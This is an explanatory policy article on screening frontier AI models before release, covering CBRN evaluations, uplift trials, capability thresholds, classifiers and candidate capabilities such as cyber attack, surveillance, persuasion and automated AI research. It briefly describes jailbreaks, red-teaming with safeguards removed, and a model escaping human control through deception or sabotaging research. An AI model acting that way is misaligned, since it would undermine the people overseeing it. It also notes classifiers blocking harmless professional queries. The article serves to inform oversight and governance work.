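# Restricting dual-use AI software before release, beyond chemical and biological hazards

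## How AI models are screened for chemical, biological and radiological hazards

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest yet reached. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, write computer code and work through long tasks with software tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build them. Both a chemist and someone trying to make a poison can ask such a model why a reaction keeps failing.

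A capability is dual-use when it can serve legitimate work and also cause serious harm. Nuclear technology is the textbook case. Anthropic points out in a post on its nuclear safeguards that power reactors and nuclear weapons rely on the same physics. Much of chemistry and biology is also dual-use, which makes it hard for a developer to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without damaging the useful knowledge around it.

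A model is released when people outside the company can use it. Most frontier developers keep the model on servers they control and sell access through a website or a programming interface, so they can monitor what customers ask, block requests and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody can take these back once people have downloaded them, so anything the developer intends to do about a dangerous capability has to happen before release.

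Governments and companies have developed pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model's capabilities or safeguards before customers or the public get it. For chemical, biological and radiological hazards, it has five steps. First, a developer agrees to give a government body access to the model. Second, testers try the model with its safeguards reduced or switched off. Third, the developer compares their results and its own with a capability threshold, the level of measured or suspected capability at which restrictions begin. Fourth, if the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards by training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use and checking who holds each account. The fifth step is staged release, in which the developer opens the model to one group of users after another, with checks or extra safeguards in between.

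Actual releases are less orderly than this sequence, because companies also run their own tests and keep changing the safeguards after release. But the sequence helps show who decides what. Government bodies take part in the access and testing, while the company sets the threshold, the safeguards and the timetable.

### Who gets access, and on what terms

The US testing body is an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (NIST). The latest name reflects President Trump's executive order to rename AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure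 from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) traces the order's effects within NASA through the agency's internal documents.

The first agreements with developers date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which the institute receives each company's major new models before and after public release and offers feedback on their safety. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then, the older partnerships had been renegotiated and reflected the new administration's directives. CAISI had also completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That number is hard to interpret because NIST gave no breakdown by hazard or company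 and did not say how many of the evaluations took place after release.

NIST gave more detail on the terms of access. It says developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST mentions information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" as uses for the results, but no power to stop a release. The same applies to tests of hacking ability, for which the White House finalised a separate voluntary framework in August 2026 under Executive Order 14409, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

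CAISI has few weapons experts of its own and borrows them from TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce it has chaired since November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Department of Defense with the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce covers radiological and nuclear, chemical and biological security, as well as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. On paper, the United States has therefore had a body to coordinate research and testing of advanced AI models in all these fields since before the present administration took office. CAISI's own current remit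 is narrower. NIST has it lead *unclassified* evaluations and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are not among NIST's examples, presumably because so little of that work can happen outside a classified setting.

All this depends on CAISI, a very small office. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director served for days and his successor for a few months.

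The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that also tests models by agreement with their developers. It has done so for about three years, sometimes in partnership with CAISI. It does not want to become a regulator either. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not aim to mandate requirements and offers instead to help the industry write technical standards.

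### What the testers are trying to measure

Testers want the safeguards off because a refusal doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or has it and has learned to decline. This matters because people find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer despite its safeguards. The worst are universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of requests. Testing the model without safeguards shows what a successful jailbreak would expose. Testers also have to use tools, prompts and computing time to bring out the most a model can do. This is called elicitation, and if they put too little effort into it, the score will understate the model's abilities.

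Even a high score does not establish that a model increases the risk. Governments want to know its uplift, which is how much it improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools that person already has. A model that recites a virology textbook perfectly may provide no uplift, because people already have textbooks and search engines.

A relatively easy way to screen a model is to test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, the first from its partnership with CAISI. The government chose the subject. Experts wrote 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions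 are deliberately ambiguous, since the same process can make a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered around half of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The models often answered questions they had recognised as potentially dual-use, which is more worrying than their accuracy. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more as risk rose and benefit fell, but that the results showed no such relationship. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also differed considerably from the experts' ratings. If these results hold up, developers cannot rely on a model's own judgement to sort chemistry requests and need some outside filter.

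DualChem gives much weaker evidence about uplift. Scale says the benchmark is meant to show how much a novice could gain from a model, but no novices take part. It measures the share of questions a model answers correctly, and someone then has to guess what a person in a lab would do with the answers. Scale has at least kept the questions private, which guards against models having been trained on them.

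*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to measure, rather than guess, how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people spent eight weeks working in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of tasks that together model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus, with no protocols and no teacher. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

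Only four people with AI access completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), against five without it (6.6 per cent). These results do not rule out that the models helped. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. For a novice who succeeds 6.6 per cent of the time unaided, that means a chance of success with AI anywhere from below 2 per cent to about 17 per cent. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had also guessed far too high. With so few successes, a trial like this one would detect a true doubling of the odds of completing the sequence only about 36 per cent of the time.

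The partial results, however, mildly favour the AI group. In growing and maintaining cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This looks like a modest but probably real benefit, smaller than benchmark scores would suggest. Participants struggled to get correct answers from the models for the hardest design work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

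The trial has several limitations. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the steps into one continuous project. They were novices with four hours of chatbot training, and 40 per cent of those with AI access never uploaded an image for analysis. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, was one of two funders, although it had no authority over the design. The largest limitation is time. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, but they tested models from mid-2025, two of which had successors before the eight-week trial ended. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. A trial of this kind is the right way to measure uplift, but it is too slow to inform a decision about any particular release.

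### Setting a level when the evidence is thin

Developers therefore use benchmarks, exercises with experts and judgement to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic uses two levels for chemistry and biology. A model at CB-1 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy known weapons. A model at CB-2 could replace expert researchers, or meaningfully speed them up, in work on novel weapons. The laboratory trial bears only on CB-1 because it included no experts.

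In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical document released with the model in July 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic thereby committed to act as though the model had CB-1 capabilities, without claiming to have proved that it did.

OpenAI had done the same a year earlier, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses websites and carries out tasks on a virtual computer. It rated the system "High" for biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In that field, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it switched on the corresponding safeguards as a precaution.

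There is a good case for reversing the burden of proof in this way. The trial shows that gathering evidence can take a long time and still be inconclusive, and a company that waited for proof would have released several more models in the meantime. However, legitimate users then face restrictions that better evidence might have shown to be unnecessary.

Precaution is easiest at the lower level, where it requires only some filters. At CB-2, the stakes and the uncertainty are greater. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that the model without safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers. These two statements may leave readers unsure what more the model would have had to do to reach CB-2.

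Anthropic reached the same verdict on the successor, Mythos 5.1, but an outside review by MCNAIR, posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the tests behind it needed renewing. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced its latest automated test for CB-2 with Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, before Mythos 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 came out. They asked for new tests made with third parties, more tests with human participants, and independent risk assessments. These requests seem right, because the verdict on a model close to a threshold depends on how well the tests can show which side it is on, and the company that sets the threshold also chooses the tests and sells the model.

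### What the rating changes for users

A developer that treats a model as dangerous in some field has to decide which requests to block and for whom. Anthropic mainly uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that read conversations and flag the risky ones. When the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a request as dual-use, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic says this affects subjects including virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledges that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

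That is a serious drawback, and Anthropic has tried to reduce it. According to The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe*, over several weeks the company rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, with expert advice, and retrained the classifier on them. Healthcare workers should get more help with clinical tasks as a result. The classifier still blocks some harmless questions because Anthropic keeps a safety margin. Bad actors can disguise a dangerous request as ordinary research, and a filter that catches only the obvious cases would miss it.

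Opus 5 has lighter restrictions. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, questions about biology and chemistry do not trigger a switch to another model, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in those fields. Yet Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have the same formal rating, CB-1 rather than CB-2. The rating therefore leaves considerable discretion over safeguards, and an outsider who knows only a model's rating cannot tell what the public may ask of it. The arrangement also relies on the fallback model. A person whose question Fable 5 passes down still reaches a system with CB-1 capabilities, and safety then depends on whether that system's own defences hold.

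Anthropic offers a less restricted model to users with a good reason to need it. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* presents Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted access programmes, in which a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public, in this case for cybersecurity and the life sciences. One set of test results can therefore lead to two releases, with restrictions that depend on the user as well as the model.

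### Radiological and nuclear hazards

A company cannot judge for itself whether its model's answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because much of the information needed is classified. This problem is mostly absent in biology. Anthropic has dealt with it by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

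In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, attacking it to see what it would reveal. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a safeguard together. The NNSA listed indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had turned the list into a classifier.

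The NNSA and Anthropic tested the classifier on invented conversations, because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. They used more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the queries about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. It gave no separate result for radiological devices, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

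The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that they are rare, because the sample was small. Anthropic's overall accuracy figure of 96.2 per cent implies that only about a quarter of the test conversations were harmless, so perhaps eighty if the total was close to 300. Zero false alarms in eighty conversations is compatible with a true rate of 3 or 4 per cent. Even a rate of 1 per cent would matter a great deal in ordinary traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand conversations is about building a weapon. Out of 100,000 conversations, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 about weapons and wrongly flag 999 others, or more than ten false alarms for each weapons conversation it caught.

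The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a share of real conversations. It flagged some people who were only discussing news about nuclear weapons, prompted by events in the Middle East. Another system, which summarises many flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless because it had more context. The classifier also caught some attempts to extract dangerous material by Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running.

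## Which other software capabilities could be screened

Screening could in principle cover any capability that worries a government. The nuclear classifier exists because one agency knew which conversations were dangerous and could tell a company what to look for. It is less clear who could do the same for election interference or mass surveillance, or whether anyone should. Someone has to decide which capabilities to screen for before testing starts, and the lists that governments and developers have written so far differ considerably.

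### What the official lists contain

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks, without limiting the definition to them: helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. A model that could do these things met the definition even if its safeguards made it refuse.

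The definition introduced its examples with "such as by", so officials could have argued for adding more. The same document mentioned two obvious candidates that the definition left out. Biden warned that AI was making it easier to re-identify people and to infer their locations and habits, and he named disinformation among the harms of irresponsible use.

President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. His Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, screens only for cyber capability. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified benchmarks. Participating developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's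 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security, and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the government's criteria are too narrow.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a longer list. The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, according to the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter, writing on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers who sign must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes can include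 risks to public security, fundamental rights and society more widely, such as harm to democratic processes. Developers therefore have to consider surveillance under the code, although it isn't one of the four listed risks.

Developers' own lists are narrower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a category for further research, partly because much of the evidence is classified, and it dropped persuasion. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the list may soon change again.

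Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields that could upset the balance of power. It has no threshold for cyber attacks, but Anthropic still limits its strongest cyber capabilities to vetted users, so a company's formal list may not cover everything it restricts. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

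The lists overlap most on weapons and cyber attack, with an exception in each case. They differ on manipulation, which the EU and Google DeepMind include and OpenAI's main framework leaves out. Automated AI research appears mostly on the companies' lists. None of the lists has a separate category for mass surveillance or military targeting.

### Five tests for a candidate

A capability can be dangerous and still be a poor candidate for restriction. OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to track: there must be a plausible path to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, a severe outcome, something new compared with the tools of 2021, and harm that is immediate or cannot be remedied. These criteria are sensible for that purpose, but they leave out the drawbacks of restriction, particularly what legitimate users would lose. Whether screening suits a capability depends on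 how severe the harm could be and whether the capability can be measured, but also on whether anyone can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, how much defenders would lose, and whether the capability is available elsewhere.

How severe a harm looks depends largely on the unit used to measure it. OpenAI's main framework reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sets a far lower threshold, which includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Both definitions work well for weapons but give little help in assessing harms such as a stolen election or a population afraid to speak.

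Screening requires a test that can be run before release and is related to the harm. The laboratory trial with novices showed how hard this is even in biology, where the task is at least well defined. Some other harms depend on things a tester does not have, such as an audience of voters or a government's files.

Filters work only to the extent that harmful requests differ from legitimate ones. If a criminal and a security engineer would type the same words, the developer has to check who is asking, which takes longer and tends to favour people with an institution behind them. Restricting a capability could also leave everyone less safe if defenders, the people who use it to protect others, depend on it more than attackers do.

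The remaining question is whether a determined user could get the same help elsewhere. In an earlier report on open-weight models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took this approach by assessing their marginal risk, the danger they add to what already exists. It found too little evidence about that risk to justify restricting the models at that time, but it wanted the government to keep the option.

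Whether a capability counts as new depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a capability still counts as new after every competitor has it. If the baseline were today's tools, each careless release would weaken the case for restricting the next model. OpenAI does make some allowance for competitors' releases. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the competitor. This concession is reasonable, but a series of them could leave the whole industry with much weaker safeguards.

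The table applies the tests to six capabilities. The entries are judgements, and several would change with better evidence.

| Capability | Severity of harm | Measurable before release? | Can developers tell harmful requests apart? | Loss to defenders | Available elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Very high if attacks reach hospitals or power grids | Yes, on simulated networks | Poorly: attackers and defenders look for the same flaws | Large | Ordinary hacking tools are; the strongest models go further |
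| Codebreaking | Very high if a widely used cipher fails | Partly: testers can set known problems but cannot foresee a new method | Poorly: cryptographers test ciphers by attacking them | Large | The theory is public, but experts are few |
| Political influence | High for democracy, hard to express in deaths or money | Yes for a conversation, no for an election | Poorly from one message, better from patterns across accounts | Moderate | Yes, from campaigners, advertisers and other models |
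| Mass surveillance | High for civil liberties | Partly: results depend on the user's data | Poorly: most steps are ordinary office work | Moderate | The methods are; the low cost is newer |
| Military targeting with imagery analysis | High, and mistakes also kill | Partly: recognition can be scored, a whole operation cannot | Better from the user than from the request | Large for armed forces and relief agencies | Yes for powerful states, less so for armed groups |
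| Automated AI research | Possibly extreme, but indirect | Partly, with much judgement | Hardly at all | Large for safety research | Only from a few leading developers |

Cyber attack is the best candidate despite its poor result on telling requests apart. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had designated a model, Astra, as having reached the higher of its two cyber thresholds. Codebreaking has a similar profile, but it is less certain what a test would catch. The other four capabilities need closer examination because they fail for different reasons.

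### Political influence

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a dangerous capability until April 2025. It then moved the subject to its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), its restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains briefly that persuasion risks do not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI added that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, and pointed to its support for standards and state laws on recording where content came from.

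The argument is valid by its own criteria. A manipulated election could do enormous damage without killing thousands of people, and nobody can put a convincing price on that damage. Changes in public opinion also tend to be gradual, which gives opponents time to respond. But deaths and dollars are poor measures of this harm. The European code counts damage to fundamental rights and to society, so manipulation qualifies almost automatically. OpenAI and the code's drafters could agree on every fact about how chatbots affect voters and still write different lists.

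Politics affected the European list too. Fortune (2025) reported in April that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with a draft of the code because it made previously mandatory testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final version made harmful manipulation one of the four risks developers must always assess.

That led OpenAI to return to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation, defined as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. However, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no capability tiers for manipulation, though it sets three each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. It argues that monitoring after release deals with many manipulation risks better than testing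 beforehand. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework*, which still excludes persuasion, as the continuing foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

It is possible to define tiers for manipulation. A framework document posted by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assesses all four European risks. For each risk, it defines tiers based on what a model can do, sets out safeguards for each tier, and estimates when models may reach the higher tiers. It is harder to establish whether a test exists that could determine which tier a model belongs in.

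Such a test looks feasible for single conversations. Researchers have already found chatbots to be very persuasive, as Fortune notes, so there is an effect to measure. A tester could ask people for their views on a political question before and after they talk to the model, and do the same with people who talk to a professional canvasser. Comparing the model with a canvasser, rather than with no persuasion at all, comes close to measuring uplift because a political campaign can already hire good talkers.

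Changing people's answers in such a test is still far from changing an election result. A campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot, and those voters will also hear from the other side. But a model can hold thousands of conversations at once, while a canvasser can speak to only one household at a time. A persuasion score could therefore overstate or understate a model's political effect. It gives a developer reason to monitor the model more closely, but only a weak reason to withhold it.

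Restricting persuasive ability would also prevent beneficial uses. Fortune mentions research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. Harmful and beneficial persuasion both depend on finding the argument that will move a particular person. Training that ability out of a model would be difficult and might make the model worse at explaining things.

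OpenAI's preference for monitoring therefore deserves more credit than its definition of severe harm. A single persuasive message about immigration looks much the same whether it comes from an honest activist or a foreign intelligence service. The difference shows when a hundred accounts produce variations of the message under invented names, and only the company that runs the model can see them all. Developers cannot monitor open-weight models after release, so this argument does not cover them. A developer that plans to publish a model's parameters should have to measure how persuasive the model is first, even if a developer that keeps them on its own servers can reasonably wait.

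### Mass surveillance

Surveillance with a language model is mostly cheap clerical work. The user collects posts, photographs, purchase records and location data. The model picks out details that might identify someone, such as a dialect word, a former employer or a view from a window. It compares them across accounts, proposes a name and writes a profile. The user can then repeat this for everyone in a city.

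Each of these steps was possible before, so a test of whether a model can identify a person misses most of the uplift, which lies in the lower cost per person and the number of people who can be profiled. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to compile a profile. A million profiles would take two million hours, or about a thousand analysts working for a year. Few governments would spend that on people they had no reason to suspect. If a model does the same work in a minute for a few pence, expense no longer stops governments from profiling those people.

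A tester could measure some of this. Volunteers could let researchers remove the names from their old accounts and ask a model to identify the owners. The researchers would count correct identifications, wrong ones and the cost of each. The test would be worth running because a model that often names the wrong person creates a different danger from one that is usually right. But the result would apply only to the data in the test. A police force with phone records and a camera network might do far better with a weak model than a stalker could with a strong one.

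Misuse is hard for a filter to detect from individual requests, because summarising a file or comparing two writing styles is nearly always harmless. Journalists use the same methods to trace the owners of shell companies, and investigators use them to find fraudsters. Researchers checking whether a medical dataset is anonymous have to try to identify the patients in it. A developer can refuse an open request to identify a stranger from a photograph, but is much less likely to recognise a surveillance programme split into ten thousand separate requests to summarise a document.

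Executive Order 14110 treated re-identification as a data problem. Its text in the Federal Register called for the government to collect, use and keep data lawfully, and for agencies to use privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit what anyone can learn about an individual from a dataset. This seems the better approach. The scope of the European *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also supports it, though only indirectly. The code's safety and security chapter applies to model providers and not to AI systems, the products built on top of models, and surveillance becomes dangerous largely through the system and the data connected to it.

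Developers can still forbid surveillance in their terms of use, watch for customers who process personal files in bulk, and publish what their models can do. But withholding general-purpose models because they can read documents quickly and find connections would mean withholding almost all of them.

### Military targeting

To help choose targets, a model needs to find objects in satellite or drone images, compare them with earlier images, and combine the results with other intelligence about what a building or vehicle is for. Relief agencies do much the same after an earthquake, when they look for collapsed houses and passable roads. Evaluators can score object recognition using images with known contents, but whether the model would make a strike more likely or more deadly depends on the weapons, the intelligence and the people in command.

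The greater difficulty is that the state is often the customer for targeting capabilities, whereas screening for biological weapons assumes that the state wants to keep the capability away from nearly everyone. The taskforce that lends CAISI its weapons experts covers conventional military capabilities, and its founding members include the Department of Defense. Three days after Executive Order 14409, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The same departments could examine a model's military abilities and buy the model for those abilities, in which case a high score would count in its favour.

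This can be a problem even when everyone acts in good faith. A defence ministry may have good reason to believe that better targeting spares civilians and that its rivals will use AI anyway, but it will still be a poor judge of whether it should have the tool. There is no obvious outside judge either, because much of the evidence is secret.

Screening could do more against other users, such as an armed group that has commercial satellite images but no trained analysts. A capable model might help such a group a lot, and account checks could make the model harder to access. Export rules on imagery software also address foreign users, although powerful states can train their own models.

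The practical limits on the developer's own government are law, oversight by elected representatives and the terms of the contract. Contract terms can lead to open conflict, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. The memorandum also requires the agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable and operate within the law. For targeting, this is probably a more useful test than a limit on capability like the biological threshold. A model that mistakes a school for a barracks is dangerous because it is not good enough at its task, and the military has its own reasons to want to know about that before release.

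### Automated AI research

A model that can do AI research might speed up the development of every other capability in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for AI research capability.

OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches "High" when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can improve itself through fully automated research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, for instance a full generation of model improvement every four weeks.

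There are also two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate at which its models' overall capabilities improve, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

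This doubling of the rate of progress would square a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, which makes training 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so training becomes 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective, not 18. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate, because twice the effort does not always bring twice the progress. OpenAI's speed test for its "Critical" level is five times the pace of 2024, so a company could pass Anthropic's threshold well before it reached OpenAI's.

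The evidence about where models stand comes mainly from the developers. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold it then used, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, without waiting for a clear answer on the threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current definition comes from the new version and a clarification in April. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in a blog post, described in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that companies should not pursue it until they can do so safely. This statement does not cover the more pressing case, in which people still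 direct the research but models do a growing share of it. Both companies' thresholds can be met while humans are still nominally in charge.

Pre-release screening also fits this capability badly because the danger begins inside the company, often months before any customer sees the model. A developer could never release a model and still use it to build the next one. The safeguards reflect this. At "High", OpenAI requires stronger security but does not require restrictions on who may use the model. At "Critical", it would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards were adequate. Anthropic plans to log all critical activity in its AI development and use AI to check the logs for problems. It also recommends that the industry adopt controls to stop a company's chief executive from misusing a model.

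Filtering requests would achieve little, because the code that trains a dangerous model looks like the code that trains a harmless one, and safety researchers need the same help. Testing a model before a company uses it at large scale in its own research could work. CAISI already receives some unreleased models, but access would have to come earlier, and the testers would need to see how the company works as well as how the model scores.

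Anthropic's threshold also shows how ease of measurement can affect which capabilities are tested. In principle, the threshold covers research in energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because the other fields are harder to assess and partly because automated AI research could soon bring progress in all of them. Starting with AI research is defensible, but listing "automated research" as a tested capability overstates what the tests cover.

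### A wide list or a narrow one

People who favour a wide list can argue that omissions in developers' frameworks can spread into law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the European rules. If a company leaves out surveillance because it is hard to measure, lawmakers may never consider it. A narrow list also rewards developers for testing only the abilities on it, while new ones can appear in areas nobody thought to test. The European duty to look for further risks offers modest protection against this.

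An even wider approach would drop the list and limit general capability. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed something close to this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each set level. The proposal would start with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of ten means, roughly, that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

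A limit of this kind would catch capabilities that nobody had named. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders cannot check. Developers also couldn't use a general score to decide which requests to block. A government could use it to decide when to look more closely, but testers would then still need a list of specific capabilities to test.

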